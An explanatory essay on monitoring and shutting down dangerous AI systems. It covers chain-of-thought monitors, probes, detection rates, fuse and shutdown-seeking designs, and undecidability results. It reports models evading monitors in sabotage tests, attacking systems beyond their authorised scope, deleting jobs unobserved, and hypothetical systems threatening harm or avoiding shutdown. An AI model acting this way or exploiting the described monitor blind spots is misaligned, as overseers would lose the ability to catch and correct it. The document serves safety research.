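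That question may have needed no written reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. But Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models could. The household robot would probably leave written traces if it plotted a murder over months, but it would need very little reasoning to hand over ten tablets instead of one.

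The sabotage tests are closer to what a watchdog would face. OpenAI rebuilt parts of its computer systems in isolation and gave the model a real coding task along with a sabotage task, such as disabling monitoring. The monitors didn't see the sabotage instruction. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did far better, and a sensitive one built for this test caught nearly every successful sabotage attempt. OpenAI's regular monitoring system was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

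The value of a model's chain of thought and actions as evidence depends on whether the model is trying to hide something. Under ordinary conditions, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. In the sabotage tests, the actions were more informative, because a model can leave a sabotage plan out of its text but must still act to carry it out.

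OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra controls its reasoning so well. It is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training.

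A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for risky training environments that the company modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

Architecture may still affect monitoring in future. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

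### Probes

A probe bypasses the model's words and reads its activations. The simplest kind calculates a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ; flag if score > t.

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one point in the network, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights and t is the threshold. A network may have thousands of activations at that point, so the probe needs thousands of multiplications, compared with the billions the network needs for each token. This makes the probe the closest of these monitors to the small circuit that supporters of the watchdog have in mind.

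To set a probe's weights, researchers record the network's activations on texts labelled as having or lacking the property they want to detect. One simple method sets each weight to the difference between the two groups' average activations. Other methods adjust the weights gradually until the probe makes as few errors as possible on the labelled texts.

Suppose a network has only two activations, one that rises when the subject is death and one that rises when the system is about to act. Real activations rarely have such neat meanings. Murder plans average 5 and 3 on these activations, and recipes average 1 and 2. Using the differences, 4 and 1, as weights gives murder plans an average score of 23 and recipes an average score of 6. A threshold halfway between them, at 14.5, separates the two groups.

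A crime novel with activations of 5 and 0 scores 20, so the probe flags it. If the system represents a plan to poison the resident as a routine change of dose, with activations of 1 and 3, the plan scores 7 and passes. The probe has mostly learned to detect the topic of death, because that was the biggest difference between the two groups.

Better examples help. If researchers add crime novels to the harmless group, training could produce weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 7. The murder plans then score 8 and are flagged, while the novel scores 5 and the recipes score 3, so both pass. But the disguised poisoning scores 4 and still passes, because the examples included nothing like it.

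Researchers can't easily collect real examples of a model planning to misbehave. OpenAI's monitor has a severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI reports that only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered that level. Researchers therefore have to write examples themselves, or instruct or train a model to misbehave. A probe fitted to such examples may detect that the model is playing a part or following an instruction to deceive, and miss a plan the model forms on its own.

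Some probes do work on cases unlike the examples they were fitted to. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers studied a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to insert weaknesses into computer code. They fitted probes to yes-or-no answers to simple questions, without including the trigger or the bad behaviour, and these probes could catch the sleeper agent. But the researchers had built the bad behaviour into the model themselves, which may have made it easier to detect than a plan that arose by accident.

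In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by language models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and more than 90% on versions trained to reason. The probes were equally simple in each case, so the improvement probably came from the larger models representing the difference more clearly.

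Boxo and colleagues also looked for more than one signal of deception. They trained a probe to detect deception, removed the information it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They could repeat this about 20 times in one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 times in two larger ones, so these models had no single "deception" signal for a watchdog to monitor. Many of the signals may have reflected tone, subject or style that happened to accompany deception in the examples.

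Anthropic already uses probes in its products, but to detect dangerous users rather than an AI system's own intentions. It expanded these probes to detect more signs of high-risk behaviour after studying 832 accounts that it had banned for misusing its models in cyberattacks. Examples of dangerous users are much easier to find than examples of AI systems that plan to kill people.

### Thinking about a killing without planning one

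A novelist asks the robot's model to write a convincing poisoning scene, and a safety analyst asks it which of the resident's tablets would be dangerous to take together. In both cases, the model has to represent a victim, a method and a death, as it would if it were planning to poison the resident. But in a murder plan, the system chooses actions because they lead to a real person's death. Ward and colleagues' test for intent captures this difference, but applying it requires knowing the system's values and alternatives, which can't be reliably determined from a transcript or a probe.

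A careful system also has to think about death to avoid causing it. The robot's model might write, "These two tablets together could stop her heart, so I'll leave one out." A monitor that halted the robot for writing "heart" would interrupt the reasoning that protects the resident and give the owner a reason to prefer a robot that never considers the danger.

Anthropic described a related problem with one of its monitors in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor sometimes missed misaligned actions that a model had considered and then rejected, and Anthropic wanted it to catch the clearer cases. Flagging these cases makes sense when a person will review the transcript, because a rejected plan may reveal something about the model. An automatic halt would need to treat rejected plans more leniently, or it would stop many systems that had made the right decision.

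The monitor could look for signs that a plan is fictional, but a system's description of its situation may be wrong or dishonest. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the environment had given the model false information about its internet access and "the model believed it".

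In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found clear evidence in the model's environment that the internet was real, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. A monitor that accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation would have allowed the attack.

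A system can mention a rule and still break it. OpenAI's system card reports findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises. In transcripts chosen because they were more likely to contain violations, Astra always considered which targets were within its authorised scope, but often went on to attack others. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated had influenced its behaviour.

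### Detection rates in practice

AI companies now run monitors on their own systems and publish some of the results. They mostly measure detection with artificial attacks, because they can't count real plans that nobody noticed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 that looked for misaligned actions in the company's internal coding work. The April update covered newer monitors based on Claude Opus 4.6, including one that reads only what the main system writes and another that also reads the instructions given to that system. The table shows some results.

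| Test | Source | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks | Anthropic, February | 91% |
| 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute | Anthropic, February | 100% |
| Sabotage conversations selected for stealth, chain of thought only | Anthropic, April | 96% |
| Artificial chains of thought about high-stakes actions | Anthropic, April | 72% |
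| A hard benchmark of 20 cases | Anthropic, April | 87% |
| The same benchmark within very long transcripts | Anthropic, April | 32% |
| The best attack strategy designed by a human tester | Anthropic, April | About 0% |

The human tester came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses reliably without detailed information about them. It also considers the test with very long transcripts less realistic, because in actual use the monitor runs many times during one transcript. Still, no single figure describes how well these monitors work, because the results ranged from 0% to 100% depending on who designed the attack and how much they knew.

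Axios reports a less favourable result for Anthropic's monitoring. In a test with 40 specially designed simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials, the monitor missed 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time. It must have caught the remaining 12 in some trials and missed them in others. If each attack went through all ten trials, the average detection rate per trial was between 23% and 47%.

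Twenty of the 40 attacks escaped the monitor in all ten trials. If the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack in each trial, an attack would escape all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so probably none of the 40 would have done so. The monitor must therefore have had systematic blind spots, and running it again would have done little to remove them.

Later filtering can also discard a correct flag. In Anthropic's April arrangement, a second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that read both instructions and responses. When researchers added five attack transcripts to a day's traffic, this stage passed on four. It also discarded the first stage's flags on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the research centre GovAI, argues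 that outsiders can't tell from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish how effective their monitoring is overall. One reason is that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag artificial attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer.

Even a perfect monitor will miss an attack in traffic it doesn't check. According to a security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the cyber incidents that led to a higher risk rating all occurred in a type of traffic that Anthropic's monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2%. In a separate case, an agent whose traffic was not monitored deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Since then, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced AI agents, and OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools.

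Anthropic's monitors mostly read transcripts after the model has acted. Anthropic argues that this can work because a misaligned model would probably attack more than once. If a model attacks independently with the same probability at each of many opportunities, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%. Otherwise it either never attacks or gives the monitor at least two chances to catch it. This argument is reasonable when people can reverse the sabotage, but the resident needs the monitor to catch the first attempt.

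### False alarms when plans are rare

Suppose a company's AI systems take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, better than most of the published results. It raises

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms and 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms a day.

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is true. The monitor is wrong about very few harmless actions, but there are a million times as many harmless actions as harmful ones. This is the *base-rate problem*. In general, if a share p of actions is harmful, the monitor catches a share d of them, and it flags a share f of harmless actions, then

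share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the alarms in this example to be true. The designer could reach that rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor would then miss more of the 10 harmful actions.

If people review the alarms and spend five minutes on each, the company needs more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. They would soon learn that nearly every alarm is false, which would make it harder to pay attention to a real one. If the monitor halts the system automatically, it causes 10,000 needless halts a day.

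A second monitor could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 9.8 true alarms and 10 false ones, which a few people could check carefully. But a crime novel that looks like a murder plan to one language model will often look like one to another. The first monitor's false alarms are already the most misleading cases, so the second will probably remove fewer of them than it would if its mistakes were independent.

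Anthropic's figures show a similar problem. In February, the monitor raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, a third step summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. None of the flagged actions contributed significantly to the dangers the report covered.

Real incidents can be even rarer than in the example. The Next Web reported four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 481,000 harmless transcripts in that search. People can review that many transcripts over several weeks with the help of further filters, but a watchdog has to produce its result before the robot hands over the tablets.

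### How capable these monitors are

The monitors that recognise plans best are capable learned systems. Anthropic's are versions of Claude Opus, one of its most advanced lines of models, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, in its monitorability tests. Such monitors can connect a cancelled nurse's visit with an order for rat poison because they have learned a lot about nurses and poison, which also makes them far harder to check than the small monitor in the original proposal.

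Letting a monitor reason before it answers also helps it catch more sabotage. Anthropic compared a monitor that answered immediately with one that wrote a chain of thought first. In one set of 69 successful sabotage attempts, detection rose from 70% to 93%. The share of ordinary traffic flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%, which would mean 70,000 more alarms a day in the example with 10 million actions.

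A probe is a partial exception, since its calculation is simple enough to build into a small circuit. But it relies on the main system to recognise the intention, which is probably why Boxo and colleagues' probes failed on the smallest models. An engineer can check the circuit's arithmetic, but not that its weights represent an intention to kill. Retraining the main system may also change what its activations mean, and engineers would then have to retest the probe and perhaps refit it.

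Using a capable model as the monitor also brings back the worry that it might cooperate with the system it is supposed to watch. Anthropic ran small tests of whether a Claude model acting as monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. The company found nothing concerning, but cautioned that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model had done most of the grading.

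## Letting the system's own choice trigger the shutdown

In some designs, a dangerous system itself chooses the action that shuts it down, so no monitor has to recognise a dangerous plan. One relies on a false belief that engineers build into the system, and others rely on an unusual goal.

### A fuse made from a false belief

In 2010, Drahflow proposed on LessWrong that engineers fit AI systems with a fuse. They would give each system the false belief that putting 5 volts on a certain red wire turns all human DNA into fluorine and has no other effect. The voltage would actually set off a violent chemical reaction next to the system's processors. If the system ever decided to kill everyone, the wire would seem the easiest and surest method, so the system would apply the voltage and destroy itself. Drahflow's replies to critics are in *All of Drahflow's Comments + Replies*.

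In Drahflow's example, a programmer carelessly tells a system to maximise the number of people alive in a million years. The system collects DNA samples, exterminates humanity, gathers resources for 999,000 years and then produces as many new people as it can. The fuse seems to avoid the need to define "kill" and "human", because the belief refers only to a wire, a voltage, certain DNA sequences and fluorine. The system infers that the people would die, and its goals determine whether it chooses that outcome.

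Even in this example, the wording of the belief matters. The wire would supposedly destroy the stored DNA samples too, so the system would use it only if it had recorded the sequences in some other form.

### Why the belief must have probability 1

Almost everything the system learns about physics will be evidence against the belief. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a belief H after some evidence E:

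P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)].

If the system starts with P(H) = 1, then P(not H) = 0 and the second term in the denominator is 0. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so P(H | E) = 1 whatever the evidence, provided that P(E | H) is not 0.

Evidence can overturn a belief even if its starting probability is very close to 1. Suppose the system gives the belief a probability of 0.999999 and runs independent experiments, each with a result 1,000 times more likely if the belief is false. The probability falls to about 0.999 after one experiment, 0.5 after two and 0.001 after three. Drahflow therefore wanted the probability to be exactly 1, with protection against rounding errors.

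Because P(E | H) must not be 0, the system must always have some way to explain contrary evidence. Drahflow expected it to conclude that its sensors were faulty, that it had set up the experiment badly or that the effect was peculiar to the red wire. The conclusions can be strange. If a camera that makes one error in a million pictures shows that the wire leads to explosives, the system becomes certain that the camera has made an error, because it is certain that the wire does nothing except destroy DNA.

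One commenter objected that a capable system would read about the fuse online. Drahflow replied that, because of the post, a red wire on an AI system would very likely be fake, but that this system would still be certain its own wire was real.

### Killings that don't trigger the fuse

The fuse triggers only if the system wants people dead, as an end or as a means, so it never responds to killings that are side effects. A commenter gave the standard example of a system that makes paperclips and wants the atoms in people's bodies, but wouldn't get any paperclips by turning their DNA into fluorine. Drahflow answered that people would fight back, giving the system a reason to kill them directly. Another commenter replied that the system might find people useful at first and take over without their noticing. The factory program that poisons a village would also meet no resistance if the villagers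 didn't know about the poison.

An AI that wants to spare even a few people also won't use the wire. For example, a household robot that wants to poison the resident so that her nephew inherits can't use a method that would also kill the nephew. To cover such plans, Drahflow suggested more false beliefs, including that one command kills a chosen percentage of humanity and that another kills a named person. The second command would do nothing. The robot would notice that the resident was still alive, remain certain that the command works, and try it again. Ideally, it would keep trying the command instead of poisoning her, but the belief doesn't rule out other methods.

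A system could also harm everyone without killing them, and Drahflow gave the examples of freezing people or keeping their brains in vats. Drahflow accepted that no list of fuses would be complete, but thought each fuse would still cover many plans.

The description of the victims can also become outdated. If people someday copy their minds onto computers, they will no longer have DNA, so destroying DNA won't kill them. A system that needed fluorine might then make some human DNA and energise the wire, destroying itself and anyone whose mind was running on its hardware. Drahflow admitted not having considered this, and suggested that the belief could instead refer to any region of space that can learn a pattern within a certain time. That would also cover dogs and many computers, and choosing a better description brings back much of the difficulty of defining a human.

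### What the belief does to a harmless system

The fuse might do the most damage to a system that wants to protect people, because such a system would consider the wire the most dangerous object in the world. If it estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental voltage, it would expect the wire to cause about 8,000 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. It would have reason to spend as much on guarding the wire as on fighting a disease that killed that many people a year. It might also remove the wire, which would leave no fuse if its aims later changed.

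A system that was merely curious might spend enormous resources trying to explain how one wire can change atoms all over the planet. It would be certain that the wire can do this, but no theory that fitted its experiments could explain how. A commenter compared this to the *principle of explosion*, the rule in classical logic that anything follows from a contradiction. The system could draw wildly wrong conclusions wherever its certainty about the wire conflicted with ordinary observations, and its designers would find it hard to predict where.

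Drahflow agreed that such a system is deliberately broken, but argued that it could still be useful because its false belief concerns only one specific wire. Experiments could show whether the belief made the system useless. The argument is fair for a system that rarely reasons about its own hardware, but less convincing for one that designs electronics or investigates its own faults, because it will repeatedly have to reason about the wire.

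Self-modification may remove the mechanism. A system could move to computers far from the charge, or take the wire apart for its materials. A software version of the fuse avoids those problems, but Drahflow recognised that the system might rewrite its code and leave out a routine that seemed pointless. The belief might survive, because a system certain of it would have reason to pass it on to its successor, but the next version might lack the code that shuts it down.

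### A system whose goal is to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, change the system's goal rather than its beliefs. They propose a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. It would operate in an environment where it cannot shut down until it either develops a dangerous ability or completes enough work for people. The system would therefore work in order to shut down, much as a person might work for a salary.

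If the designers worry about hacking, for example, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with cryptographic codes. The system has to earn access by doing useful tasks unless it learns to crack the codes, in which case it opens the safe and shuts down. The designers can also put the shutdown instructions on a website to guard against internet access, or put the button outside a robot's locked room to guard against its escape. In each case, shutdown is meant to be the easiest use of the dangerous ability.

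Most goals other than shutdown give a system some reason to stay on, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind this worry need more defence. Goldstein and Robinson also think a shutdown goal has an advantage over harmless-looking goals such as making 1,000 paperclips. A system with the paperclip goal might make a million paperclips, be 99.999% sure that it had succeeded, and still use resources to become a little surer. A system that has shut down can't take further precautions.

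Conitzer calls his version a shutdown safety valve, after the valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. The system's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work if it can't achieve that. It runs inside two nested *sandboxes*, which are restricted computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can escape from it and reach the shutdown button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it, so that pressing the button is much easier than reaching the outside world.

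Each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. A system that has gained internet access might get out with a single visit to a certain website. For a system that is good at manipulating people, the designers could provide puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating the staff.

Unlike the fuse, these designs respond to what the system is able to do, whether or not it intends to hurt anyone. They could therefore stop a system that would have killed people as a side effect, if it first needed a new ability. They would be less useful against the overdose, because a household robot that can hand over one tablet needs no new ability to hand over ten.

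### When the safety valve would work

Conitzer sets out assumptions under which developers would never build a dangerous system. For every dangerous set of abilities, four things must hold:

- A weaker set of abilities is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- The developers test a system with abilities between the two before they try a more powerful one.
- That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
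- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose hacking ability runs from 0 to 10, and a system can escape at level 5 and becomes dangerous at level 8. If the developers build systems at levels 3, 6 and 9 in turn, the second one shuts itself down and they never build the third. If they jump from level 4 to level 9, they get no warning. They also get no warning if the dangerous system is bad at hacking but very good at manipulation, and they forgot to provide a way out that it could reach through manipulation.

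Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and uses the exercise mainly to show how much could go wrong. The last assumption depends on the developers, not the AI. A company whose product keeps shutting down might strengthen the inner sandbox each time, until it becomes easier for a system to manipulate someone outside.

People could also come to depend on a system that works well for years and then suddenly finds a way to shut down. Conitzer therefore recommends ways to shut down that a system finds either at once or never. A resident who relied on such a robot for her heart medicine would still need someone else to bring the medicine if the robot shut down.

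### Harming people to obtain shutdown

The most troubling objection to these designs is that hurting people may be the quickest way to get switched off. If a household robot injures the resident, its maker will probably shut it down quickly. A robot that wants to shut down could therefore have a reason to injure her that an ordinary robot doesn't have.

*Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft on LessWrong, argued that a system that manipulated people into switching it off wouldn't do them significant harm, because the only result would be shutdown. A commenter pointed out that the system might do something terrible first. It might also have no reason to stop at a threat, since actual harm would make shutdown more likely and it could still threaten further harm.

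Another participant replied that any AI system whose goal depends on what people do could make threats, and that people should commit to shutting down a shutdown-seeking system as soon as it makes a plausible threat. The commenter then compared two systems that threaten to blow up a building, one demanding $100 for a staple factory and the other demanding shutdown. The first system puts its goal at risk by making the threat, because people can respond by switching it off, which would stop it from making staples. Switching off the second system would achieve its goal. People also have more reason to give in to the second system, because shutdown ends the danger, whereas the first system might still blow up the building after getting its $100.

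This seems right, and it makes always giving in look risky. Giving in could limit the damage from a single threat, but it would also teach systems that threats work.

In their published paper, Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as a problem with the system's surroundings, which designers can correct by making misbehaviour lead to a worse result for the system than useful work. They suggest a "slow shutdown", which reduces the system's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, without turning it off completely.

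Suppose the robot values a full shutdown at 1 and has a 90% chance of getting one through its work. If injuring the resident brings a full shutdown with 99% probability, the robot prefers injury, which has an expected value of 0.99 against 0.9 for work. If injury instead brings a slow shutdown that the robot values at 0.2, the robot prefers to work. The calculation depends on what the robot expects people to do. A frightened resident is likely to shut the robot down fully, and a robot that expects this still has its original reason to injure her.

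Goldstein and Robinson also argue that a failed design does limited damage because the system shuts down and its designers can try again. That is reasonable in their example, where the system starts producing disturbing pictures instead of the cute animals its designers wanted, but if the robot has already killed someone, shutting it down doesn't undo that harm.

A system might also do harm while making sure its shutdown succeeds. Conitzer mentions one that blows up the world, and another that first creates more AI systems to check that it has really shut down. A system that wants to stay off forever might try to prevent people from switching it on again. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an attempt to disempower humanity would be riskier for the system than pressing the button, because people might stop it. They add that people who notice such an attempt can let the system shut down at once.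 Both replies are stronger when the button is within reach, because a system that is still locked out of its safe may have no simple alternative.

### Installing the goal

Goldstein and Robinson suggest training a system in an environment with a shutdown button and rewarding it whenever it presses the button. The system may then learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. If so, it has a reason to disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. A system that values shutdown by any means has a reason to use more destructive methods. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the system aims to press the button and shut down as a result.

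*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way training can go wrong. A system that learns to value shutdown may also learn to value the steps that lead to it. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 to the system and each step towards it is worth 0.1. Walking away and back earns another 0.1 each time, so the system can gain more by pacing in front of the button than by pressing it, which gives it a reason to stay on.

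A commenter on the draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* argued that a general-purpose model rewarded for pressing its shutdown button in training would learn to press it only in the training environment. The commenter also asked what shutdown would mean for a group of programs that run many copies of a model and can train new ones. Goldstein and Robinson replied that designers can give systems built on language models a goal in plain English, and that for some of these systems, designers could define shutdown as adding nothing more to the system's memory.

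An instruction in English is easy to write, but Conitzer notes that a prompt is never the only influence on a language model's output. If earlier training taught the model to complete every objective, it might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, and make large changes in the world in the meantime.

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their proposal doesn't solve the problem of a dangerous system that behaves well during tests to get released. It also doesn't help if the system's goal later changes. In both cases, the system may reach the shutdown button and not press it.

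### Control over beliefs and control over goals

The fuse requires engineers to control one of the system's beliefs completely, but they don't need to know or choose its goals, which would be valuable if they had tried to give it decent goals and failed. Shutdown-seeking designs require engineers to control the system's main goal, but don't rely on false beliefs. The system should know exactly where the shutdown button is and what it does.

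This difference matters more as a system learns. As the system with the fuse learns more physics, it gets more evidence that its belief about the wire is wrong, and only the fixed probability keeps it from drawing that conclusion. A shutdown-seeking system still has a reason to press its button, whatever it learns about the button. But it may also learn other ways to shut down, including ways that harm people.

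A language model has no table of beliefs in which an engineer could set one probability to 1. Training might make the model say that the wire destroys DNA, but it might not rely on that claim when planning a killing. Engineers can't set the model's goals directly either, but they can test in many different situations whether it presses a shutdown button.

Engineers who could reliably install a goal might prefer to install a good one and do without the shutdown button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below a set level, which a machine can measure. In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed a goal that would leave a system indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson think the exact balance this requires would be harder to train than a desire for shutdown.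 The theorems in *The shutdown problem* also suggest that indifference is hard to achieve, since agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways.

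## What a monitor can decide or enforce in principle

To protect people from a robot, a monitor could examine the robot's program before it runs and decide whether running it will harm anyone, or it could let the program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Mathematicians have proved limits on both approaches, but the limits on the first do not automatically apply to the second.

### The halting problem

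The best-known limit on deciding in advance what a program will do comes from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program and input.

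In brief, the argument starts by supposing that an algorithm called Halt can determine whether any program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is that the program stops, and stops if the prediction is that it runs forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong about at least one program.

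### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to show that nobody can write their function Harm(R, D), which is supposed to return "true" if running the program R on the input D will harm humans. They imagined a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and has two lines:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and finishes in a finite time.

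The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm gives the correct answer for every program and input.
2. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so the first line of HaltHarm cannot hurt anyone. HaltHarm harms people only if it reaches the second line.
3. HaltHarm reaches the second line exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm therefore returns "true" for HaltHarm exactly when T stops on I.
5. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by writing HaltHarm for the T and I in question and giving it to Harm. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, Harm cannot exist.

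Suppose a household robot is programmed to check the even numbers from 4 upwards and to give the resident a fatal overdose if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it since Christian Goldbach raised the question in 1742. A checker would have to settle Goldbach's question to tell whether this robot is dangerous.

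Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing a superintelligence. They assumed that such a system could simulate any other program and that its language would include an operation like HarmHumans.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result, now called Rice's theorem. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Here, a program's behaviour means the output it gives for each input, or the lack of output if it runs forever. In symbols, if φₓ is the function that program number x computes, and P contains some but not all such functions, then the set {x : φₓ ∈ P} is undecidable.

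The proof resembles the one for HaltHarm. Suppose programs that never give output lack the property. Choose a program q that has it, and build a new program that first runs T on I and then behaves like q. The new program has the property if T stops and never gives output if T runs forever, so deciding whether it has the property would mean deciding whether T stops. If programs that never give output have the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

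Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's structure. For example, an algorithm can decide whether the description of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) has at most 100 states by counting them. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore describe the theorem too broadly when they say it covers any non-trivial property of a Turing machine.

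Whether the theorem covers intention depends on how intention is defined. Ward and colleagues test for intention by what a program would do in different circumstances, which is a property of its behaviour, so the theorem applies. The theorem does not cover definitions that refer to the program's internal calculations. But the HaltHarm argument still works for these if the second line makes the program plan a killing, because deciding whether it will ever form that plan requires deciding whether T stops.

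### What these results leave open

The proofs rule out a single procedure that works for every program, but it may still be possible to check a particular one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI but accepts that they can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

People can sometimes settle individual cases of a problem that no general procedure can solve. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of the general problem with the *busy beaver*, a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. The record holder among machines with five working states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge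 settled the remaining cases and proved that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. The general problem is still undecidable, but the participants only needed arguments that worked for those particular machines. Engineers who want to verify one robot likewise need an argument only for its program, although that program is far larger.

A checker can also refuse any program that it cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues define successful containment as blocking harmful programs and allowing all others, and the contradiction depends on both requirements. A checker that approves nothing will never approve a harmful program, and a more useful one approves only programs that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses one such arrangement, *proof-carrying code*, in which the AI has to supply the proof. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even if finding it was hard.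 Refusing the robot that tests Goldbach's conjecture would be little loss, but the checker would also refuse useful, harmless systems whose safety nobody can prove, which at present would include any robot controlled by a large language model.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They think this won't help with a superintelligence, because its programming language would be fully general and its input would be the state of the world. The first reason is weak, since people can still write verifiable programs in a general language. The second is more serious, because a proof that a robot will never kill anyone needs an accurate model of medicines, stairs and frail people, and nobody has one. But this difficulty has little to do with the halting problem, because HarmHumans is harmful by definition in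 Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, so the checker doesn't have to work out what harms people.

When the paper attracted press attention, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), writing that the argument does not preclude practical work on making AI safe. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that people run billions of programs every day without a guarantee and are confident that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which is a reasonable worry, but they did not prove it.

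Real computers also have finite memory, whereas the proofs assume unlimited memory. A program with 100 bits of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state, so it will run forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such a program, but at a billion steps a second the check could take about 40 trillion years.

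### A filter on every output

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building AI systems that always halt instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Many neural networks already halt for any single output because they perform a fixed number of arithmetic operations. An engineer could so in principle test every possible input, but there are far too many to do this in practice. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶.

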